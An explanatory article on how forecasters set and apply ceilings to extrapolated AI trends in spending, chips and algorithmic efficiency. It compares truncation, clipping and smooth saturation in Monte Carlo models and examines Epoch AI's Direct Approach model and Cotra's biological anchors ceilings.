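# Setting ceilings on extrapolated trends in AI spending, energy, chips and computing efficiency

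## Why an extrapolated AI trend needs a ceiling

Forecasts of advanced AI often start from trends in computing. Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. For leading language models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Assuming this growth continues, a forecaster can predict when a given kind of AI will arrive by calculating when training compute will pass the amount they think it requires.

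Growth at such rates cannot last long, because within ten or fifteen years it would require more money, power or chips than the world can supply. Forecasters therefore set a ceiling, an upper limit on the extrapolated quantity, mostly by judgment. They call a ceiling binding when it is low enough to change the result.

### The usual decomposition

Most of these forecasts break training compute into parts and extend each part separately. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 article from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, does this for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecaster needs the amount of training compute that such AI requires, and then growth rates for three factors that multiply together:

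effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is the amount of computation a dollar buys, counting both hardware and running costs. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result since a reference year. Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors model has much the same structure.

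If each factor grows exponentially, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, and the arrival date takes one line:

years to arrival = (log R − log E) ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

Here R is the requirement, E is effective compute today, and the three g's are the growth rates of the three factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. An OOM is a factor of ten, so growth of 2.5 times a year is 0.40 OOM. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so the forecaster gives each a probability distribution, draws one value from every distribution, and computes a date. Each such pass is a Monte Carlo run, and the dates from thousands of runs form the forecast. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists the default 80% intervals in Epoch AI's 2023 version as 34% to 91.4% a year for growth in spending and 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year for algorithms.

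Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, is the most convenient source for recent rates. It reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute. This suggests the estimates are consistent, though the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023.

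Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run of 2026 costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁷ FLOP. (The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary used about half that.) If algorithms have improved by 0.4 OOM a year since 2023, or about 16-fold in total, effective compute is 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Suppose also that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.5, price-performance by a factor of 1.49 and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 OOM. Effective compute then grows by 0.97 OOM a year. The 2023 article's central value for the requirement is around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which is 3.8 OOMs higher than the 2026 level. At that growth rate, effective compute would reach the requirement in about four years, in 2030.

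By then the largest run costs about $36 billion, a large but not implausible amount. The same article, however, gives the requirement a standard deviation of about three OOMs. If the requirement is one standard deviation higher, arrival comes in 2033 and the run costs $610 billion. If it is two standard deviations higher, the formula still gives a date, 2036, even though the run would cost $10 trillion.

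### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Spending is the easiest factor to check because it can be compared with the size of the world economy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts a trillion dollars at about 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and almost 1% of gross world product (GWP), the world economy's yearly output. Those percentages are consistent with round figures of $33 trillion for US GDP and $120 trillion for GWP. The table starts from $1 billion of spending in 2026 and uses illustrative growth rates to find the first year in which spending exceeds each threshold.

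| | 1.8× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP ($330 billion) | 2036 | 2033 | 2031 |
| All of US GDP ($33 trillion) | 2044 | 2038 | 2035 |
| All of GWP ($120 trillion) | 2046 | 2039 | 2036 |
| Spending in 2036 | $360 billion | $9.5 trillion | $276 trillion |

In the middle column, spending reaches 1% of US GDP in a little over six years and all of US GDP only five years after that. It reaches gross world product about seventeen months later. Growth of 3% a year in both the US and world economies would delay each of these points by less than half a year.

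The columns can also be read as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of an uncertain growth rate. In 2036 the median outcome is a single training run that costs 29% of US GDP, which is extreme but might be defensible if AI were already transforming the economy. The 90th percentile is more than twice gross world product (GWP). With a lognormal distribution through these points, spending exceeds GWP in about one in six Monte Carlo runs in 2036, and in about seven in ten by 2041. Mean spending in 2036 is around $300 trillion, which is higher than the median because a few enormous values dominate the mean.

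The upper tail becomes absurd while the median still looks plausible, so a reviewer who checks only the median will miss the problem. Part of the problem comes from drawing one growth rate and holding it for the whole Monte Carlo run. If the rate is redrawn each year, fast and slow years partly cancel, and spending passes gross world product (GWP) by 2036 in only about one run in 900. But this delays the problem only briefly, because the median path itself passes GWP in 2039.

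The tail growth rate in this example, 3.5 times a year, is the current central estimate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an earlier extrapolation that Google DeepMind commissioned, had training costs growing 2.5 times a year, and the November 2026 dashboard has 3.5.

### Four quantities that forecasters confuse

A ceiling of "1% of GDP" means nothing until the forecaster says 1% of GDP spent on what.

The smallest candidate is the cost of one training run. The most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart that draws on Epoch AI's database and runs to July 2026. This is an amortised cost, which spreads the price of the chips over their working life and charges the run only for the time it used them. Buying the cluster costs far more. If the trends in Epoch AI's extrapolation continued, the amortised cost of developing a leading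 model in 2030 would be billions of dollars, while the cluster would need about $200 billion of investment. A forecaster who takes a starting value from one measure and a ceiling from the other will be wrong by an order of magnitude or more.

A company's yearly spending on compute is larger still, because it also covers experiments, models that are never released, and serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. They found that final runs made up 12% and 23% of the total at two smaller Chinese companies. Company totals have since grown a great deal. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing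 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its rival Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was just under $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Capital expenditure by the big cloud companies is the usual proxy for the industry's yearly investment, though it covers everything they build. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up company guidance for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts that at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast for nine companies, including four in China, of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

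The last quantity is the installed stock of chips, accumulated over years of investment. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this number from each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which does not account for how well the chips perform in practice. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, by Epoch AI's estimate. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a listing from November 2026, lists 2.6-fold growth over the latest year.

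| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, Anthropic and OpenAI | 4× and 3× | Epoch AI |
| Capital expenditure of four cloud companies, third quarter of 2026 | 1.84× | Fitzgerald |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
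| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | Epoch AI |

When a trend reaches its ceiling depends as much on its starting point as on its growth rate. The cost of one run could grow several hundredfold before reaching 1% of US GDP, but industry investment passed that level some time ago and is now about 3%. Although industry investment grows more slowly than run costs, it starts from about $1 trillion. At 70% a year (an illustrative rate, near the recent trend), it would equal GWP in nine years, well before the cost of a $1 billion run growing 2.5-fold a year would.

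A ceiling on investment slows growth in the stock of chips without stopping it. Chip sales in 2025 added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents to that stock. If sales froze at that level, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.

The growth rates in the table also cannot all continue, however much anyone is willing to pay. A leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If the computing power used by each run keeps growing fivefold a year, with run length unchanged, and installed capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world in under six years.

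### Where ceilings come from

Some ceilings come from what people will pay, which depends on their beliefs about returns and so can move quickly in either direction. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which further growth has to draw on borrowing, new investors or savings. But *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which one sufficiently large training run can automate all work, and the best level of AI investment rises rapidly to double-digit percentages of gross world product. Anyone who finds that model persuasive will want a much higher ceiling than one based on company accounts.

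Others come from what the industry can build by a given date. These depend on lead time, the time between deciding to build capacity and using it. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a chip factory typically takes about three. Such a ceiling always applies to a specific year, and it rises as construction catches up. It can limit growth even when money is available. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

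Physics also sets a ceiling on FLOP per dollar. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy at any given temperature, known as Landauer's limit, and practical chips will run into other obstacles well before they reach it. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware. If price-performance could improve by the full 50-fold, it would take about ten years at a growth rate of 1.49 times a year. Investor sentiment doesn't affect this kind of ceiling, although estimates of where it lies differ.

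### Why a ceiling is a judgment

Finding a trend's ceiling by looking for the point in the data where growth begins to slow is almost impossible, because growth slows very little while the quantity is far below the ceiling. In the logistic curve, the standard S-shape, growth is exponential at first and levels off at a ceiling L. When the quantity is x, its exponential growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where k is the initial rate. At a hundredth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be with no ceiling.

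AI growth rates are not measured precisely enough to reveal a ceiling well in advance. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute runs from 4 to 6 times a year, which on a logarithmic scale is more than 10% either side of the central estimate. If growth were logistic, the slowdown would stay within an interval that wide until the quantity reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. From there, a trend that kept growing fivefold a year would reach the ceiling in less than a year and a half.

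Chip sales show how hard it is to tell whether growth is nearing a ceiling. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. A single model can also give a false sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 even as the buildout of infrastructure continued.

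Forecasters have also seen slowdowns that were not there. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters predicted, among other things, the cost of the largest AI experiment. Some of the teams Hadshar quotes thought costs had flattened out at around $10 million. The median forecasts of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, implied spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050. By comparison, growth of 3.5 times a year is 250%, and the cost of the most expensive run has already risen from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions. The superforecasters' growth rates are long-run averages, so they could still prove right if growth collapses later.

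This may not matter much for a forecast that stops in 2030. *AI in 2030* takes continued growth as its default and finds no compelling reason why it would fail by then. Forecasts of transformative AI usually run decades further, into years when the table above shows spending in the trillions. Historical data can supply a growth rate for those years, but the forecaster has to find the ceiling elsewhere.

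## Ways to build a ceiling into a probability distribution

A forecaster who sets a ceiling also has to choose how to handle draws that exceed it, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of ceiling. The forecaster can discard those draws, set them equal to the ceiling, reshape the whole distribution so that it approaches the ceiling smoothly, or model growth as slowing before it reaches the ceiling. The forecaster can also treat the ceiling as uncertain and give it its own distribution.

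This section uses one example to illustrate every method. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for AI spending in some future year is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of spending is normally distributed. The median is $200 billion, and the log standard deviation (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of spending) is 1.15. About two-thirds of draws therefore lie between $63 billion and $630 billion, and the 90th percentile is $873 billion. The ceiling is $300 billion, and about 36% of draws lie above it.

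### Truncation and clipping

Truncation discards the draws above the ceiling and rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. JuliaStats' *Truncated Distributions*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the general formula. With only an upper ceiling L it becomes

new density at x = f(x) ÷ F(L) for x ≤ L, and zero above L

where f is the original density and F(L) is the probability that a draw falls at or below the ceiling. Here F(L) is 0.638. The new median is the value that had half of that probability, 0.319, below it in the original distribution, which is about $116 billion. A reader can check this with the functions in R Documentation's *LognormalTrunc*, using a log mean of 5.298, a log standard deviation of 1.15 and a maximum of 300.

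Clipping keeps every draw but moves the high ones down to the ceiling:

x = min(v, L)

where v is the original draw. Statisticians call the result a censored distribution. The median stays at $200 billion, because the draw in the middle of the distribution was already below the ceiling. But 36% of the probability now sits on exactly $300 billion, and every percentile from the 64th upwards is the same number. As JuliaStats' *Censored Distributions* points out, this happens even when the original distribution is continuous.

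The software company Wolfram warns in its documentation that people often confuse clipping with truncation. One way to choose between them is to consider what a draw of $900 billion means. Under clipping, it means that developers would have spent $900 billion but could only spend $300 billion, so the draw keeps its probability and still counts as high spending. Under truncation, it is an impossible outcome, and its probability is spread across the possible outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities.

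### What truncation does below the ceiling

The rescaling multiplies the density everywhere below the ceiling by 1.57. In the example, this raises the probability that spending stays under $100 billion from 27% to 43%. If the ceiling exists because developers cannot raise more than $300 billion, this increase makes no sense, since that limit is no reason to think spending under $100 billion is more likely.

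The distortion gets worse when the forecaster truncates whole Monte Carlo runs. In the earlier illustration, spending starts at $1 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant but uncertain rate, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 1.8, 2.5 and 3.5 times a year. If the forecaster discards every run that exceeds $300 billion in 2036, only about 9% of runs survive. Their median growth rate is 1.6 times a year, so the 2036 ceiling lowers the median forecast for 2027 from $2.5 billion to $1.6 billion. Clipping the same runs would have left the 2027 median unchanged.

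Truncation is the right rule when the ceiling is evidence about the input itself, because truncation computes a conditional probability. If a chip's efficiency cannot exceed some physical value, any probability the distribution puts above that value is a mistake and belongs on the values that are possible. Similarly, someone who learns from company accounts that spending in a past year was below $300 billion should truncate an old estimate for that year, because the accounts make the lower values more likely.

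Truncating a distribution fitted to an expert's estimates can distort those estimates. Suppose an expert who already believes that spending cannot exceed $300 billion gives a median of $200 billion, and the forecaster fits a lognormal for convenience. Truncating that lognormal at $300 billion lowers the median to $116 billion. The forecaster should instead refit the distribution so that its median is $200 billion after truncation.

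### Smooth saturation

Clipping implies that spending follows its trend exactly until it hits the ceiling and then stops dead. A smooth function avoids the sharp corner. One used by Epoch AI is

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

where v is the value without a ceiling and l is the ceiling. When v is small compared with l, the function returns almost exactly v. As v grows, the result approaches l without reaching it.

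*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a different function for the world's usable computing capacity:

g(v) = v ÷ (1 + v/l)

This one bends earlier. The table gives the output of each rule as a share of the ceiling.

| Value without a ceiling | Clipping | κ | *GATE*'s function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the ceiling | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 63% | 50% |
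| 200% | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 300% | 100% | 95% | 75% |

When the trend is at half the ceiling, κ gives a value 21% below the trend, and *GATE*'s function gives one a third below it. So "a ceiling of $300 billion" means different things in different models. When the trend reaches $300 billion, spending is $300 billion with clipping, $190 billion with κ and $150 billion with *GATE*'s function.

Both functions preserve the order of the draws, so the new median is the function applied to the old median. For κ this gives 300 × (1 − exp(−2/3)), or about $146 billion. For *GATE*'s function it gives $120 billion, nearly as low as truncation. Truncation lowers the median by discarding high draws, while the smooth functions lower it because $200 billion is two-thirds of the ceiling, where they already reduce values substantially.

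A forecaster who believes that growth will be unaffected until close to the ceiling can use a sharper bend:

x = v ÷ (1 + (v/l)ⁿ)^(1/n)

With n = 1 this is *GATE*'s function, and as n grows it approaches clipping. With n = 4 it lowers a value at half the ceiling by only 1.5%, and the median in the example is $191 billion. The drawback is that it adds one more parameter that nobody can measure.

A 21% loss from the bend is only 0.10 OOM, which is less than six weeks of growth if effective compute is growing by 0.97 OOM a year, as in the earlier illustration. The flat stretch after the bend usually matters far more than the bend when forecasting when AI arrives, but the bend can have the larger effect on a forecast of dollars spent in a particular year.

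### A ceiling with its own distribution

Few forecasters would insist on a ceiling of exactly $300 billion, so a model can treat the ceiling as uncertain, for example as lognormal with a median of $300 billion and an 80% interval from $100 billion to $900 billion. In each Monte Carlo run, the model draws spending and the ceiling independently and keeps the smaller value.

The spike disappears because the clipped runs now end at different values. About 18% of runs end above $300 billion, but the median falls from $200 billion to about $142 billion, even though the median ceiling has not changed. This happens because many of the low ceilings cut runs that a $300 billion ceiling would have left alone, while high ceilings don't raise spending in runs where it was already modest. A reviewer should therefore expect the median to move when uncertainty is added to a ceiling.

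Independence is a strong assumption. If AI is very profitable, spending will probably grow faster and investors will probably be willing to pay more. If the two draws were perfectly correlated, the ceiling would bind in only 8% of runs, compared with 39% under independence, and the median would return to $200 billion.

The model should draw the ceiling once per run and keep it. If it draws a new ceiling every year, spending will jump up and down for no reason, and a run that lasts decades will eventually draw a very low ceiling by chance.

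### Limiting a path over time

The methods so far limit the distribution for a single year, which is enough for a question about that year. Forecasting an arrival date requires a path through all the years, and the forecaster has to decide whether to apply the ceiling to the level or to the growth rate.

Applying a ceiling to the level of spending is simple. The model extrapolates the trend as if there were no limit, then passes each year's value through min, κ or a similar function. This works poorly when the ceiling moves. Suppose the unlimited trend is a hundred times the ceiling, and the ceiling then doubles because new power plants have opened. Modelled spending doubles at once, which is realistic only if developers already had the money and construction crews ready.

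Applying the ceiling to growth avoids this, because the growth rate depends on where spending actually is. The logistic curve described earlier, with growth rate k(1 − x/L), is the standard choice. Its solution is easy to compare with the other rules. If u is the value that the trend would have reached without a ceiling, and x₀ is the starting value, then

x = L × u ÷ (u + L − x₀)

When the starting value is small, this is almost the same as *GATE*'s function for levels. In the example, spending starts at $1 billion and reaches about $120 billion, instead of the $200 billion it would have reached without a ceiling. If the ceiling doubled after spending had levelled off at $300 billion, growth would resume at half its original rate, and spending would take time to catch up with the new ceiling.

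For the efficiency of hardware and software, *GATE* slows growth in another way:

growth rate = g × (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

Here H is efficiency, H₀ its starting value, H_max its ceiling, and g the growth rate without a ceiling. The growth rate depends on the remaining gap to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so growth slows from the start. In the spending example, which starts at $1 billion, this rule halves the growth rate by the time spending reaches $17 billion, whereas a logistic curve would have reduced it by only 6%. The median outcome is $32 billion, compared with $120 billion for a logistic curve with the same ceiling and trend.

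The logarithmic rule is easier to defend for efficiency than for spending, because each doubling of efficiency may well be harder than the last. A $300 billion ceiling seems unlikely to affect a company deciding whether to spend $10 billion. The rule also depends on the start date. It sets the fraction to one at the start, so restarting the model in a later year with the same g removes the slowdown that had built up.

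Some forecasters set the speed of the slowdown and let the ceiling follow from it. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's model, does this for the cost of computation. In one scenario, the yearly improvement fades to 5% of its current rate by 2050. If improvement starts at 1.32 times a year and fades exponentially to that level over 30 years, the total gain can never exceed about 16-fold. This is the same curve as *GATE*'s logarithmic rule with a constant g, but the ceiling is not stated, so a reviewer has to calculate it. The post says an S-shaped curve would probably be more realistic for these costs, but avoids it because it needs another parameter that is hard to guess. It does state its ceilings for spending, which are $1 billion and $100 billion in its two scenarios.

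The next table puts the example's results together. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 200 | 387 | 873 |
| Clipping at 300 | 200 | 191 | 300 |
| Truncation at 300 | 116 | 129 | 248 |
| κ with a ceiling of 300 | 146 | 154 | 284 |
| Logistic curve from 1 to a ceiling of 300 | 120 | 126 | 223 |
| Clipping at an uncertain ceiling, median 300 | 142 | 194 | 401 |

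Running a separate forecast for each of these rules is more informative than letting the model pick one at random in each run. The US environmental regulator, the EPA (2001), gives similar advice about candidate distributions in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment. It recommends a separate simulation for each one, because ad hoc probabilities inside a single simulation hide how much the choice matters. For ceilings, three separate forecasts with medians of $116 billion, $146 billion and $200 billion show how much the result depends on the rule, which a single blended forecast would obscure.

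### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, published in 2023, follows the usual decomposition of effective compute and uses several of these methods at once.

The compute requirement for transformative AI comes from a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of its training data. The model estimates how much training an AI would need before a judge required a very long text to tell its writing from a human expert's. The length of that text has an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments), anchored to the length of a scientific paper. Another factor, with a median of 53, accounts for human judges being slower than an ideal statistical judge. Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound on the requirement, so it multiplies the distribution's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7 on the logarithmic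 scale, which reduces a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

The model also accounts for the failure of training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP to produce transformative AI. It uses a Bayesian update that makes low requirements less likely, rather than ruling them out by truncating the distribution from below at that point, because a large enough run might not have had time to succeed. Changing beliefs about the remaining values is right here because the failure is evidence about the requirement.

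Investment starts at $60 million and grows exponentially in the background. Each year the model applies

investment = κ

where p is the largest share of GWP that anyone would spend on a training run. The model draws p once per run, and the ceiling then rises with the world economy. GWP starts at $117 trillion, and its growth rate has an 80% interval of 0.4% to 4.75% a year.

Epoch AI draws p, a percentage, from a lognormal distribution in which ln p has a mean of −1.96 and a standard deviation of 1.82. The median is therefore exp(−1.96), or 0.14%, and the 80% interval, which Epoch AI calls tentative, is 0.0137% to 1.46%. In 2023 dollars, the median ceiling is $165 billion, with an 80% interval from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

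A lognormal distribution has no upper limit. About 14% of draws put the ceiling above 1% of GWP, about 1% put it above a tenth of GWP, and about 1 in 6,500 allows a single training run to cost more than the world produces in a year. A simulation with 10,000 runs will usually contain one or two draws that extreme. They have almost no effect on the median forecast, but the mean is more sensitive, since the 1% of draws above a tenth of GWP account for about 30% of the average ceiling.

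Truncation is the right fix here because a share above 100% is impossible and discarding one draw in 6,500 barely changes the rest of the distribution. Giving the log-odds of p a normal distribution also keeps p below 100%. With the same median and a standard deviation of 1.82 on the log-odds scale, the 80% interval is 0.0137% to 1.43%, almost the same as the original. Both methods only enforce the 100% limit, and neither justifies a ceiling of 50% of GWP. A forecaster who thinks the share could never exceed 10% has to state that limit and truncate there.

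The model applies a separate ceiling to algorithmic progress, again with κ. The specification draws this ceiling, in orders of magnitude, from a lognormal distribution with a median of 5.2 and an 80% interval of roughly 2.2 to 12. Because the lognormal describes an exponent, the upper tail is very long. In one run in ten, the ceiling allows algorithms to become at least a trillion times more efficient than at the start, so it will hardly ever limit progress in those runs. The interval came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

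For hardware, the remaining factor, the model extends the trend in the speed of top graphics chips (GPUs), then adds a gain from specialising them for AI. This gain has a median of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year and a fixed ceiling of 250-fold. The model converts speed into FLOP per dollar by assuming a price of $5,000 per chip and a working life that lengthens as hardware progress slows.

### How faults show themselves

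Many mistakes with ceilings are visible in the output. A histogram should have a spike at the ceiling if the model clips, and no spike if it truncates or uses a fixed smooth function. A spike at some other value often means that the model has a second, forgotten ceiling. The median can also reveal mistakes, because clipping at a value above the median doesn't change it. If a forecaster meant to clip at $300 billion and the median fell from $200 billion to $116 billion, the software truncated the distribution instead.

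Forecasters can also truncate a distribution at the wrong step. Lumivero's *Truncation Settings*, a manual page for the risk-analysis program @RISK, notes that truncating a distribution before shifting it gives a different result from truncating it afterwards. If a forecaster truncates chip spending at $300 billion and then adds $50 billion for buildings, the total can reach $350 billion, which is correct only if the ceiling was meant for chips alone.

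Mistakes with units cause larger errors. The Direct Approach specification expresses p as a percentage, so its median is 0.14 before dividing by 100. A programmer who forgot to divide would set the median ceiling at 14% of GWP, or more than $16 trillion. Two quick tests catch most errors of this size. The model should reproduce the uncapped forecast when the ceiling is enormous, and no run should exceed the ceiling when it is tiny.

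It is also worth checking a specification's equations against its text, because one may be updated without the other. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its interval for growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246% a year, but the equations printed on its page still contain the old values. With middle values for everything else, the background trend reaches the ceiling around 2040 under the old growth rate and around 2030 under the new one. The printed interval for algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year, is even older and matches a staff poll that Epoch AI stopped using in July 2023.

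The printed equation for a chip's working life uses the ratio of this year's chip speed to last year's where it should use the yearly growth rate. A footnote gives the life in years as 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1), where r is the growth rate, and works out that chips would last 12 years if progress stopped. The ratio is 1 when progress stops, so the printed equation gives a life of 13 months. Testing the equation against the footnote's 12-year example is enough to reveal the error.

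The most instructive slip turns a ceiling into a floor. For gains from specialisation, the specification multiplies chip speed by

10^max((t − 2022) × h, log₁₀ 250)

where t is the year and h is the yearly gain in OOMs. Stopping the gains at 250-fold requires "min". With "max", every chip gets the full 250-fold gain from the first year, and the gain grows without any ceiling after that. At the median rate it would pass 250-fold in about 2046, just when the ceiling was supposed to take effect. A plot of chip speed would show a jump of more than two OOMs at the start and then a flat stretch in the specialisation gain, the reverse of what a ceiling should produce.

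The program probably did not repeat the appendix's misprint and apply 250-fold as a floor, though only the code that Epoch AI published alongside the model can confirm this. According to the footnote on chip life, the model's settings give 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023. For a $5,000 chip with a three-year life, that means about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If this figure already included a 250-fold gain, the underlying chip would have run at less than 10¹¹ FLOP per second, about ten thousand times slower than the H100, which *GATE* puts at around 10¹⁵.

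## Setting a ceiling on spending

Forecasters usually express a spending ceiling as a share of GDP or GWP, so that it rises with the economy. They choose the share by comparing AI with large past projects, estimating what investors could earn, or working out what companies can finance. The ceilings range from about a hundred billion dollars to more than ten trillion, partly because they apply to different quantities.

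### Cotra's three ceilings

The best-known spending ceiling comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would need, then forecast when a developer could afford it. In her model, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3% a year.

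Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning, which derives the doubling time for spending from company finances. At the end of 2019, the largest technology companies each held between $50 billion and a little over $100 billion in cash, and their market values were about ten times as large. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for an AI project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by about 2040. She thought a whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, so she allowed $100 billion for the run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

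Cotra based the 1% ceiling instead on two American megaprojects. She estimated that the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years and that the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years, and she assumed that a single training run could reach about 1%. She considered using a share of gross world product (GWP), but chose GDP because it offered more reference points. One percent of GWP is now $1.2 trillion, while 1% of US GDP is $330 billion. Spending that doubles every two years would take almost four years to grow from the lower figure to the higher.

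The date at which the ceiling binds follows from her inputs. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so with 3% growth 1% of it is $243 billion in 2025. If t is the number of years after 2025, spending in billions of dollars meets the ceiling when

2^(t/2) = 243 × 1.03^t

This gives t = 17.3, so spending reaches the ceiling in 2042, when a run costs about $400 billion. It would get there in 2033 if it doubled every year, or in 2047 if it doubled every 2.5 years. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra used a doubling time of 2.5 years and read a date of 2050 from her spreadsheet, three years later than this formula gives.

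Her second ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Price-performance starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, so at a constant rate it would reach the ceiling in 2078. Cotra told Filan that hardware had improved by about 12 OOMs in 75 years, and that she chose the limit by guessing that the next 80 years would bring half as much progress on a logarithmic scale. In 2022 she raised her starting value almost tenfold, which would bring the date forward to 2070.

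The third ceiling limits the gain from better algorithms, and each biological comparison, or anchor, has its own limit. The last column below assumes that progress continues at Cotra's rate from 2025 until it reaches that limit.

| Anchor for the compute requirement | Requirement halves every | Maximum gain | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2048 |
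| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2045 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2045 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2052 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2055 |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2058 |

Cotra used logistic curves for hardware and algorithms, so progress slows before these dates and levels off after them. She told Filan that her ceilings take effect from about 2060 onwards. She also said she had "basically nothing to go on" for the algorithmic ones.

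Faster growth changes the order in which the ceilings bind. At the illustrative 2026 rates used earlier, algorithms gain 0.4 OOM a year, so a ceiling of two OOMs counted from 2025 would bind in 2030. The spending ceiling would bind in 2033 and the hardware ceiling in about 2061. A reviewer who changes the growth rates in an old model should therefore recompute the date for every ceiling, because one that was previously too distant to affect the result may now determine it.

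### Testing the megaproject analogy

The historical figures behind the 1% are not very solid. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, puts both projects at 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. Four years at that level would total 1.6%, not 3.6%. Cotra's figure for Apollo is closer to NASA's entire budget, which peaked at about 0.8% of GDP.

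The totals are also lower than hers. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, when US GDP averaged roughly $210 billion, so it cost about 1% of a year's output. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, equal to about 2.4% of GDP in 1966, the program's peak year.

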